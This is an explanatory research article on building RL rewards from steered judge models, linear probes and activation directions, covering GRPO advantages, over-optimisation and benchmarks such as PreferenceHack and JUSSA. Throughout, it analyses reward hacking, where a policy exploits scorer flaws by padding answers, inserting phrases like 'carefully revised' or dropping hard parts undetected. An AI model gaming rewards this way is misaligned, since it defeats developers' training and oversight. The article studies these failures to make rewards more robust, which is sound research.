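# Training language models on rewards computed from steered activations

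## What is a steering direction, and how can it become part of a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers score a language model's responses and adjust the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Usually a person, a program or a second model reads each response and scores it. A language model computes many internal numbers as it processes text, and researchers can measure or change these numbers while the model runs. Some have begun to use this access to build rewards. They either change the internal numbers of the model that does the scoring, or measure the internal numbers that a response produces and use the measurement as a score. They hope to reward qualities such as honesty or politeness, which no simple rule can check and which are expensive to label by hand. It is an open question whether training on such a reward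 improves the model or only raises its score.

### Activations and directions

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at layer $\ell$ each token position has a vector $h_\ell$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the thousands for a model of ordinary size. This vector is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, describes how each layer reads from the stream and writes back to it, and how the model produces its next token from the stream's final contents. "Activations" is the general word for such internal vectors. They exist only for one pass over one text, and changing them does not alter the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

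A steering direction is a vector in this $d$-dimensional space that shifts the model's behaviour towards or away from some trait when added to the activations. The usual way to find one is to subtract two averages. Take a set $D^+$ of texts that show the trait and a set $D^-$ of texts that show its opposite, run the model over all of them, record the activation at layer $\ell$ each time, and compute

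$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{j \in D^-} h_\ell^{(j)}$$

Wu and Henriksson (2026) use this form in *Persona Matters*. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) pairs each example with an opposite and averages the differences, which gives the same vector if the pairs make up the two sets.

Averaging cancels what the two sets have in common, ideally leaving the trait, but it also leaves anything correlated with the trait. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the example prompts for formality pair a professional email about the quarter's performance with a text message to a friend about the same quarter. A vector computed from many such pairs would point towards formality, but also somewhat towards email and offices.

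In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the recipe for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and called the results persona vectors. Wu and Henriksson followed their procedure for seven traits. For sycophancy, one set of five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to agree with the user even if that makes its answers less accurate, and an opposing set of five asks for candour. The model answers 20 questions, chosen to bring out the trait, under both sets. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades each answer out of 100 for how well it shows the intended trait and for coherence, and only answers that score at least 50 on both are kept. The formula above is then applied to these answers, with each $h$ averaged over the tokens of the response, to give one vector per layer. Wu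 and Henriksson used the vector from a layer near the middle of the model, while *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tried a range of layers and kept the one that brought out each trait most strongly with coherence still acceptable.

Steering means changing activations during the model's pass over a text while leaving the weights alone. Three operations cover most of it:

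$$\text{add: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad \text{replace: } h \leftarrow \mu \qquad \text{project out: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ pushes it along $v$ with strength $\alpha$, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it the other way. Replacing swaps the activation at a chosen place for $\mu$, an average stored from earlier examples. Projecting out removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The length of that part is $h \cdot \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. This number, the projection, also measures how far a text lies along the trait, so it can serve as a reward without steering.

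Steering is less precise than the formulas suggest. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, towards the opposite of each of their seven traits, the quality of its short school answers fell all seven times, even when the opposite was "factual" or "serious". The humour vector lowered quality by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 32-billion-parameter model of the same family showed no significant change at the same nominal strength. A vector can therefore have effects that its label doesn't describe, which matters a good deal when the steered model is used for grading.

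### From a score to a change in the model

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is a response sampled from it during training. A scorer is anything that turns a rollout into a number. A reward model is a network trained to output a single score, usually from pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. A judge model is a language model that grades in words or by answering a question about the response. Some developers also train their judges, such as the one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which outputs a helpfulness score for each of two responses and a forced ranking between them.

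A probe is much smaller. It is a classifier, often plain logistic regression, that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training fits the vector $w$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained one to predict whether a half-billion-parameter model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, reading the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning. On unseen puzzles the probe ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one about 98% of the time. Probes are also cheap, because they need no generated text. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), which builds a full reward model out of probe-like heads, ran about four times as fast on one benchmark as a judge that writes out its assessment.

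The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Yeung and Ramaswamy raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% by selecting from 16 samples per puzzle. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used best-of-n to choose corrections to a model's false statements, and the chosen corrections kept improving as n rose to 256.

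Training goes further and changes the policy itself. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main family of methods, policy gradients, to one line. Treating a whole response as one action, it reads

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The gradient is the change in weights that would make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how much better $y$ scored than some baseline, so the update makes $y$ more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The scorer affects the update only through $A$. Because the update does not differentiate through the scorer, training can exploit a weakness in the scorer only after some rollout has triggered it.

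A KL penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, typically the policy before reinforcement learning. Developers subtract a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence from the reward or from the training objective, which keeps the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. Lambert notes that many recent training set-ups for reasoning models omit the penalty.

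### What happens when all the scores are nearly the same

The baseline deserves a closer look, because one popular choice has an odd effect on scores near their ceiling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in that work), scores them all, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

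Suppose the scorer outputs a probability and four rollouts receive 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. (*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes the nonzero advantages about ±1.22 in both cases.) The signal vanishes only when every score in the group is identical. If the scores differ at all, a scorer that rates everything as nearly perfect still drives training at full strength, based on differences in the second decimal place.

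This is welcome if those differences reflect quality, but if they come from noise or a quirk of the scorer, the policy learns that instead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true usefulness plus noise and shows that the division magnifies the noise whenever the noise is large compared with the real spread in usefulness. With a learned reward model, dropping the division raised the trained policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers. Dropping it made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from recommender systems, where an item named by one person out of 40 gets the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper regards this as a worst case, and the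 division helped in some of its runs.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, which describes the judge, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to avoid inflating small differences. Lambert points out that this also has a drawback. It gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two rollouts succeed, and the model may learn the most from those prompts. Skipping the division still seems better for scores read from activations, because they are continuous and probably noisy. A simple precaution from *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful practice tasks, is to measure how much the reward varies across the starting policy's own samples before training. This is useful because a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same score to everything the policy writes.

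### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes it from overfitting because the policy's scores also improve on fresh prompts, and the problem is what the scorer measures. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold score rose and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall came later and was gentler. In a starker case, reported in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), GRPO raised the score from a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step, from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while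 accuracy never passed 4%. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the mathematics, about two fifths of the gain in score disappeared.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A *steered scorer* is a separate model whose own activations are altered while it reads the policy's response, and its output is the reward. Wu and Henriksson built such scorers to grade school answers. Steering towards "evil" or "impolite" made the grades harsher, and steering towards "good" or "optimistic" made them more lenient. On gpt-oss-20b, steering away from "evil" raised the average grade by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average grades from the two Qwen models changed by 0.03 at most. Each persona shifted the grades of all their simulated student types in much the same way. That would matter in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any shift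 common to every score in the group. Steering therefore has to change how the scores of responses to the same prompt compare with one another if it is to change what a policy learns. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) aims at that kind of change by replacing activations in a judge with averages from labelled examples. Both works graded fixed sets of responses, and neither trained a policy on the scores.

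A *direction reward* involves no steering at the moment of scoring. Some model reads the response, its activations $\bar{h}$ averaged over the response tokens go into a projection, and the projection becomes a reward or a penalty:

$$r = \pm\,\lambda\,(\bar{h} \cdot \hat{v})$$

with $\lambda$ setting its weight against other rewards. A minus sign and a sycophancy vector, for instance, give a penalty for sycophancy. Unlike a probability, this number has no fixed ceiling at which a policy would run out of reward to gain.

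A *probe reward* is the output of a probe. For a linear probe, it is computed almost like a direction reward, as a product of activations with a vector, but the vector is found differently. Fitting a probe finds the vector that best separates the labelled examples, even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it, so a vector that predicts the labels very well can still be useless for steering. Before using their arithmetic probe in training, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether its direction affected the model's behaviour. Adding the direction to the model's activations changed accuracy no more than adding a random vector did.

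How a policy can raise a direction reward or a probe reward depends on whose activations the scorer reads. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* uses a frozen scorer, which passes each task through a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. A live scorer reads the current policy's activations, so training can also raise the reward by changing the weights in a way that moves the activations while the text stays the same.

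The remaining arrangement is *steering the policy itself*. A vector is added to the policy's activations as it trains or generates rollouts, and an ordinary scorer grades the text. This changes which responses the policy produces, and therefore which ones get graded, but any given text receives the same score as it would without steering. Chen and colleagues did something similar in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses and receives no reward. They added the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards, so that the weights had to move less towards the trait to fit the examples.

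## How does a steered model turn a response into a reward?

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Tianning Chai et al., 2025; later version in Findings of ACL 2026) describes the fullest published design for a steered scorer, the Activation Reward Model, or Activation RM. A conventional reward model needs a large set of human comparisons and a training run for each new thing a developer wants to reward. An Activation RM uses an existing language model with its weights unchanged and at most about 130 labelled examples.

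### From labelled examples to a score

The steering acts on attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head collects information from the tokens so far and outputs a short vector. The layer then combines these vectors and adds the result to the residual stream.

Each labelled example consists of a prompt, a response and a verdict on whether the response meets some criterion. The developer puts the prompt and response into a template that ends with a question such as "Does this response meet the specified criteria?" (A second template shows two responses and asks which is better.) The model reads all $n$ examples, and the developer records the output $z_k$ of every head $k$ at the last token of the input, the position from which the model produces its answer. Averaging gives one stored vector per head:

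$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_k^{(i)}$$

The examples differ in topic and correct answer, so the averages should mostly keep what the examples share, which is the task of judging by this criterion.

Replacing every head's output with its average would erase most of what the model has gathered about the response at that position, so the next step picks a subset. A model of 7 billion parameters has hundreds of heads, far too many for trying every combination. The solution comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, wanted to give image-and-text models more worked examples than fit into their input, and stored the examples as average head outputs instead. They gave each head a probability of replacement, sampled a set $m$ of heads, swapped in the averages, and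 checked how much probability the model then gave to the correct answer. Heads from successful sets became more likely to be sampled again. This is REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The update has the same form as for a policy, with the set of heads in place of the response and this reward in place of the advantage:

$$R(m) = \log P(y \mid x;\, m)$$

It is the log probability of the correct answer $y$ to example $x$ with the heads in $m$ replaced. Chai and colleagues adjust only the replacement probabilities. They run 600 of these steps and keep the resulting set of heads, $\lambda$.

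To score a new response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the model reads both with the same question at the end, the stored averages replace the outputs of the chosen heads, and the reward is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes":

$$s(r \mid p) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid p, r, \text{question};\; z_k \leftarrow \mu_k \text{ for } k \in \lambda)$$

A replaced head outputs the same vector for every response, so any difference between two scores must come from the other heads and from how later layers combine their outputs with the injected averages. Let the gap $g$ be the model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". If those two tokens take nearly all the probability, the score is approximately $\sigma(g)$. Suppose a concise answer has a gap of 1 and a padded answer has a gap of 2, giving scores of 0.73 and 0.88. An injection that adds 3 to every gap raises the scores to 0.982 and 0.993,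 so the padded answer still scores higher. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real injection changes some gaps more than others.

### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Chai and colleagues first tested the method on RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that handles text and images, picked the better response in 77.2% of pairs when steered. Without steering, the same model scored 72.0% when asked to write an assessment and then a verdict. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, scored 87.6% without steering.

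The improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.9% on reasoning but fell from 58.6% to 57.1% on the harder chat comparisons. Chai and colleagues suggest that a few examples can define a narrow task such as safety better than a broad one such as mathematics. This fits their results on an image-and-text version of the benchmark, where Qwen's accuracy on safety rose from 79.6% to 98.2%. But on RewardBench itself, accuracy rose only about 2 points on safety and about 8 on reasoning, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

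A few examples seem to be enough. The steered model reached 76.1% with 12 examples and did no better with 40. Fine-tuning on 130 examples with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, gave 73.6%, although the paper reports only one LoRA configuration.

The measured gain from steering depends on how the unsteered model is scored. When the researchers read the unsteered Qwen's verdict from its token probabilities, as they do for the steered model, it scored 50.1%, which is chance. Steering adds 27 points to that baseline. But the unsteered model scores 72% when it writes out its verdict, so it probably has some idea which response is better. Its token probabilities may simply favour one answer letter regardless of the responses, in which case part of the gain comes from correcting that bias. Injecting averages taken from unrelated examples into the same heads would help to separate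 this correction from a real change in judgement, but none of the paper's ablations does that.

The prompt format also matters for training because GRPO needs a numerical reward for each rollout. The paper defines the reward as the probability of "Yes" for a single response, but the prompts it prints for these benchmarks show both responses and have the model choose "A" or "B". A developer could use the "Yes" probability directly or convert many pairwise choices into rewards, which would take more passes through the model. Accuracy at choosing between two responses shown together doesn't establish that "Yes" probabilities are comparable across responses scored separately.

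### PreferenceHack

Chai and colleagues built the more relevant benchmark, PreferenceHack, to test whether a few examples can correct a known bias in a judge. It covers three biases in text and the same three in image captions. Each of the six parts has 80 response pairs for steering and 920 for testing, and the wrong response in every pair displays the bias.

For length, the right answer is a short, human-written summary of a Reddit post. The wrong answer is a summary by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was told to be verbose and repetitive and to add no new facts. (The paper's main text describes lengthened factual errors instead, but the code in its appendix produces wordy summaries.) For format, GPT-4o-mini turned a reply that human raters had rejected into an unhelpful list. For positivity, it rewrote a good answer as upbeat flattery with no useful information. The image parts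 apply these rewrites to false captions.

The table gives the percentage of text pairs in which each judge preferred the response without the bias.

| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, written verdict | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probabilities | 17.7 | 50.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, written verdict | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
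| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, token probabilities | 45.5 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, steered | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o, unsteered | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |

The paper's most striking result, a jump in accuracy from 1.4% to 78.4%, is less impressive than it looks. A judge that is right 1.4% of the time can tell the two summaries apart almost perfectly but prefers the wrong one. Reversing its every verdict would score 98.6%, well above the steered model, and always choosing the shorter text would score about the same. The shorter summary is the right one in all 80 steering examples, and the 920 test pairs follow the same rule, so a scorer could do well on them without getting any better at reading summaries.

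The prompt may also have contributed to the low starting point. It tells the judge to ignore length, style and tone, but also to look for "depth" and "level of detail", which a longer answer can easily appear to have.

The correction doesn't always work. For LLaVA-OneVision, a second open model of the same size, accuracy on length was 45.5% when reading token probabilities without steering and 49.2% with steering. The steered result is indistinguishable from chance, since the sampling error on 920 pairs is about 1.6 points. On format, however, steering raised the same model's accuracy from 47.2% to 79.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a developer would have to test each combination of model and bias.

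### When the favoured feature belongs to the better answer

A preference for long answers is a fault only when the longer answer is no better. PreferenceHack contains no pairs in which the longer, better formatted or more cheerful response is the better one, so it can't show whether steering has removed a judge's preference for length or reversed it. If the preference were reversed, using the judge as a reward would train a policy to write shorter and shorter responses, whatever the question.

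An experiment on another bias shows that this danger is real. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reduce its preference for its own writing. The model compared its summaries of 1,000 articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and three judges from other model families decided by majority which was better. This separated the votes in which Llama wrongly chose its own summary from those in which it was right to do so. Steering vectors built by averaging reversed 97% of the wrong votes. A benchmark like PreferenceHack would have measured only this, and the steering would have looked very successful.

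The same vectors also reversed 87% of Llama's justified votes for its own summaries when the prompt hid who wrote each summary, and 93% when the prompt revealed it. They reversed only 20% to 23% of its justified votes for GPT-3.5's summaries. The vectors therefore pushed votes towards GPT-3.5's summary, largely regardless of which was better. A vector fitted by gradient descent reversed fewer of the justified votes for Llama's own summaries (47%, with authorship hidden), but it also reversed half of the justified votes for GPT-3.5's summaries.

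These vectors were added to the residual stream, whereas an Activation RM replaces the outputs of selected heads, so it may not fail in the same way. This would be easy to test, but the test set needs pairs in which a thorough answer beats a terse one, mixed with the padded ones. Preferably, the steering examples would include some such pairs too.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to producing the behaviour that a reward needs, but under conditions that training wouldn't provide. They studied judges that score answers from 1 to 10, and added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a label attributing the text to GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. They then computed the direction in which the judge's activations moved when a cue changed the score. Adding that direction while the judge read an answer without the cue reproduced the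 biased score. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer containing the cue restored the original score. Random vectors of the same length had roughly a tenth of the effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have done the same.

Xu and colleagues applied the correction to answers whose scores they already knew a cue had lowered, but during training nobody knows which answers those are. Subtracting the vector from every rollout would also shift the scores of clean answers, and could leave the ranking much as it was. The researchers also limited the steering strength so that it disturbed the judge's ranking of answers no more than a comparable edit to the text would. That is a reasonable guard against breaking the judge, but correcting a reward that ranks answers wrongly requires changing the ranking.

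The same paper also reports that a simple linear predictor, based on how far the judge's activations lay along the bias directions, could distinguish degraded judgements from fair ones on three benchmarks not used to train it. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning it ranked a random pair of one fair and one degraded judgement correctly 82% of the time. A text-based predictor reached about 0.63. A scorer could in principle apply the correction only where the predictor flags a score as degraded, though it would then correct some fair scores and miss some degraded ones.

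### A fixed benchmark and a policy that searches

Even a better set of pairs would be fixed. Its responses are chosen before anyone knows how the scorer behaves, and each scoring mistake counts once. During training, the policy keeps producing new responses, and those the scorer mistakenly rates highly become more common.

A small calculation shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a steered scorer handles padding correctly but overrates answers that announce that they have been "carefully revised", one of the cues that Xu and colleagues tested on judges. Suppose also that 1% of the policy's rollouts contain such a sentence. In a benchmark where 1% of the pairs have this feature, the flaw costs at most one point of accuracy, and few readers of the results would notice it. In GRPO with 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance that a group contains at least one such answer is

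$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

If an announcement appears and scores slightly above 63 other responses that are tied, its advantage is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, however small the margin. Each of the others receives about −0.13. The update makes the announcement more likely, so it appears in more groups. Its advantage shrinks as it becomes common but stays positive as long as it outscores the alternatives. Real groups are noisier, and a KL penalty would slow the process, but the announcement would still become more common. Qwen misranks 22% of the length pairs when used as a steered judge, which gives the policy many more errors to exploit than a 1% error rate would.

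Benchmark accuracy is still useful to a developer. A judge that prefers padded responses 98.6% of the time will almost certainly train a policy to pad, and steering that fixes this removes the most obvious way to get a higher score. But benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how many other ways there are or how easily the policy finds them.

Chai and colleagues argue that steering should help with these too, for two reasons. The first is that developers can respond quickly to a new exploit, because a few examples that penalise it are enough to rebuild the scorer without retraining. This seems to be the method's most useful feature, since accuracy changed little between 12 and 130 examples. A developer could stop training every few hundred steps, read the highest-scoring rollouts, label a dozen bad ones and extract the averages again. However, someone would have to recognise the exploit first,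 and the policy might move on to another weakness after each repair. The second reason they give is that changing a judge's internal representations may bring it closer to the intended preference than shaping its output would, and so leave fewer shallow exploits. Their evidence for this is PreferenceHack, where the steering examples display the same bias as the test pairs.

Each result in the paper uses steering examples from the part of the benchmark being tested. A more demanding test on the same benchmark would be to steer with the length examples and measure accuracy on format and positivity. This would show whether the examples teach anything beyond the bias they display.

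The 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* names best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning as uses for the score, but neither its main text nor its appendix reports an experiment with either. The abstract of the 2026 version adds that the method is robust to "noisy exemplars and spurious reward signals". Tolerance of bad examples would be useful in practice, because one wrong label among a dozen can have a large effect. It does not show that the score would remain reliable when used to train a policy, which could exploit the scorer's errors through the responses it produces.

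### Steering the alternative and leaving the judge alone

Steering can also help score a response when the judge itself is not steered. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA), which uses steering to generate a more honest answer to the same question. An unsteered judge reads this answer beside the original and scores both for dishonesty, but only the original's score counts.

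They obtain the vector from a single example by optimisation. The example has a prompt $x_{\text{prov}}$ that invites a dishonest response and an honest response $y$ that the model gave to a neutral version of the prompt. Gradient descent then looks for the vector $v$ that makes the honest response most likely even after the provoking prompt, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t},\, x_{\text{prov}};\, v)$$

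In the main test, Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, commented twice on each of 300 poems, first with a prompt that asked it to answer objectively and then with one that said the user really liked the poem. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, should have rated the second comment more sycophantic. When the judge read each comment alone, it gave the second a higher score for 42.3% of the poems and the same score for 57.0%. When it read each comment beside a steered alternative, it scored the second higher for 76.7% and the same for 20.7%. When it compared the two comments directly, it chose the second as more sycophantic for 88.7%.

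Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. When the judge alone gave different scores, it ordered the responses correctly about 98% of the time, compared with 97% with JUSSA. Breaking ties is useful for a reward because GRPO learns nothing from them.

A second test used 520 questions covering 13 kinds of manipulation, from cherry-picked evidence to false urgency. When asked whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success, the provoked model cited a survey by a "Global Professional Development Institute" in which 92% of experts agreed. The judge scored this answer 2 out of 10 for manipulation on its own, and 7 beside a steered answer that no single factor guarantees success. The unprovoked answer's score rose only from 1 to 2. The vector came from one example of false credentials, but it also widened the gap between provoked and unprovoked answers for other kinds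 of manipulation.

The study has no condition in which the judge sees a second, unsteered answer. Comparing answers may in itself improve a judge's scores, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with honesty.

In a companion post, *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty*, the same researchers explain that models may eventually learn to work around steering that acts directly on their behaviour, so they wanted to use steering for evaluation. They did not train a policy on JUSSA's scores. Doing so would take fairly little compute, since the steered answer depends only on the prompt and the same answer could serve a whole group of rollouts. The reward would also be easier to inspect than an Activation RM's, because a person can read the steered answer and see whether it is more honest. The judge would keep any other biases it has, including any preference for length.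 The steered answer should come from a frozen copy of the model, because if the current policy wrote it, training could raise the policy's relative score by making the steered answers worse.

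## How does training against a steered scorer differ from training against a probe?

Whether steering a scorer can change the relative scores of responses to the same prompt depends on how the scorer computes a score from the steered activations. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of them, while a judge model passes them through further layers. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a steered judge, so the comparison here starts from algebra and invented numbers, which can show what is possible but not how often it happens in a real model.

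### Steering a linear scorer

Take a scorer that outputs $w \cdot h$, the weighted sum inside a linear probe. Adding a steering vector to its input gives

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

The last term does not depend on the response, so it is the same for every rollout. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean, and it does not change the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore exactly the same as without steering.

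Policy-gradient methods that don't subtract a group mean give the same result on average. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form of this result, that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose to make use of it by putting their arithmetic probe into the baseline only, so that the exact checker remains the thing the policy is trained to satisfy.

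Two implementation details can prevent the cancellation. The first is a sigmoid on the output. Suppose three rollouts have raw scores of −1, 0 and 3. The sigmoid turns these into 0.27, 0.50 and 0.95, and the GRPO advantages are about −1.07, −0.26 and 1.33. If steering adds 3 to each raw score, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.95 and 0.998, with advantages of about −1.31, 0.19 and 1.12. The sigmoid always preserves the order, but training now makes the middle rollout slightly more likely instead of slightly less likely. A developer can avoid this by using the raw score as the reward.

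Summing scores over tokens causes more trouble. Steering then adds $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ for every token, so a 200-token response gains or loses twice as much as a 100-token one, and training rewards the policy for changing the length of its responses, whatever the vector was meant to do. With a mean or maximum over tokens, the contribution is constant again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of training on internal signals, notes more generally that the choice between a sum, a mean and a maximum affects how easily a policy can evade the scorer.

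Projecting out a direction does change a linear score. If $v$ has length one,

$$w \cdot \left(h - (h \cdot v)\,v\right) = \left(w - (w \cdot v)\,v\right) \cdot h$$

Projecting a direction out of the activations and then applying a linear probe gives the same score as applying a different linear probe to the unsteered activations. Anything known about training on probe rewards therefore applies directly to this case.

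The new probe may not be the one the developer intended. Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ tracks accuracy and the second tracks length, and a probe has the weights $w = (1,\ 0.5)$, so it rewards mostly accuracy and, to a lesser extent, length. To remove the preference for length, the developer computes a length direction from example texts. If this direction is $(0,\ 1)$, the new probe is $(1,\ 0)$, which rewards only accuracy. But if the longer examples were also more accurate, the direction might be $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot v = 1$, and the new probe is $w - v = (0.4,\ -0.3)$. This probe penalises length, so a policy trained on it could raise its reward by writing less.

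### What nonlinear layers add

Suppose a scorer uses two features of a response, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$s = \max(0,\ a - 1) + 0.5\,b$$

Suppose a response's score is $\max(0, a - 1) + 0.5b$, where the first term imitates a unit in a neural network. Response A has $(a, b) = (0.5,\ 1)$ and response B has $(0.9,\ 0.6)$. Without steering, the first term is 0 for both, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3. Steering that adds 1 to $a$ makes the first term positive for both. A then scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$ and B scores $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$, so B now ranks higher. If these two responses made up a whole GRPO group, steering would change A's advantage from 1 to −1 and B's from −1 to 1.

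Steering makes B's higher value of $a$ affect the score, which it didn't before. The ranking flips when the added amount passes 0.3. Once it reaches 0.5, both responses are past the threshold, and any further increase raises both scores equally, leaving B ahead by 0.2. So stronger steering doesn't always have a stronger effect on the comparison. A real judge has thousands of such thresholds. It also has normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to a standard size, so a very large added vector can leave the response with little or no influence on the score. A rising average score is therefore weak evidence that steering is working.

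For weak steering there is a general formula. Adding a small multiple of $v$ changes a score $s(h)$ by about $\alpha\,\nabla s(h) \cdot v$, so the gap between two responses changes by about

$$\alpha\left(\nabla s(h_A) - \nabla s(h_B)\right) \cdot v$$

A linear scorer has gradient $w$ everywhere, so the gap does not change, but a judge's gradient depends on the response, so the gap can increase or decrease.

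Fel and colleagues use $\nabla s(h) \cdot v$ as one measure of reliance, or how much an output depends on a concept. They distinguish reliance from expression, which is how much of the concept is present in the activations or the text. In their example, a reward model can safely notice agreement with the user, as long as the agreement doesn't earn a higher score. A probe reward or a direction reward measures how much of a trait a response expresses, whereas steering a judge is an attempt to change how much its verdict relies on the trait, while still having it judge the response's other qualities.

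That freedom makes a steered scorer attractive, but it also makes its weaknesses harder to predict. In the example, a small rise in $a$ adds nothing to the unsteered scorer's reward and the full amount to the steered scorer's. If $a$ stands for candour and phrases such as "to be frank" also raise it, steering has made the scorer reward an empty phrase. The same steering could stop some other trick from earning reward. A linear probe weights its input in the same way for every response, so at least the direction it rewards in activation space can be read from $w$. Learning what a steered scorer rewards requires experiments with the steering applied, since tests of the original model may not carry over.

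### What a stored average hides

The Activation RM, described in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, replaces a head's output at the last token with a stored average. Unlike adding a vector, this deletes whatever the head would have carried about the response at that position, so that information can no longer reach the score through that head.

Replacing a head that carries the length of the answer is meant to remove that information from the judge. But heads often do more than one thing. If the same head also carried information about whether the answer dealt with every part of the question, the judge may no longer detect omissions, and a policy could drop the hard half of an answer without losing reward. The loss is partial, since other heads may carry the same information and the replaced head still works normally at earlier positions. It is also easy to miss, because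 the search for heads keeps the sets that give correct verdicts on the labelled examples. If all of those examples are complete answers, a judge that can't detect an incomplete one will pass.

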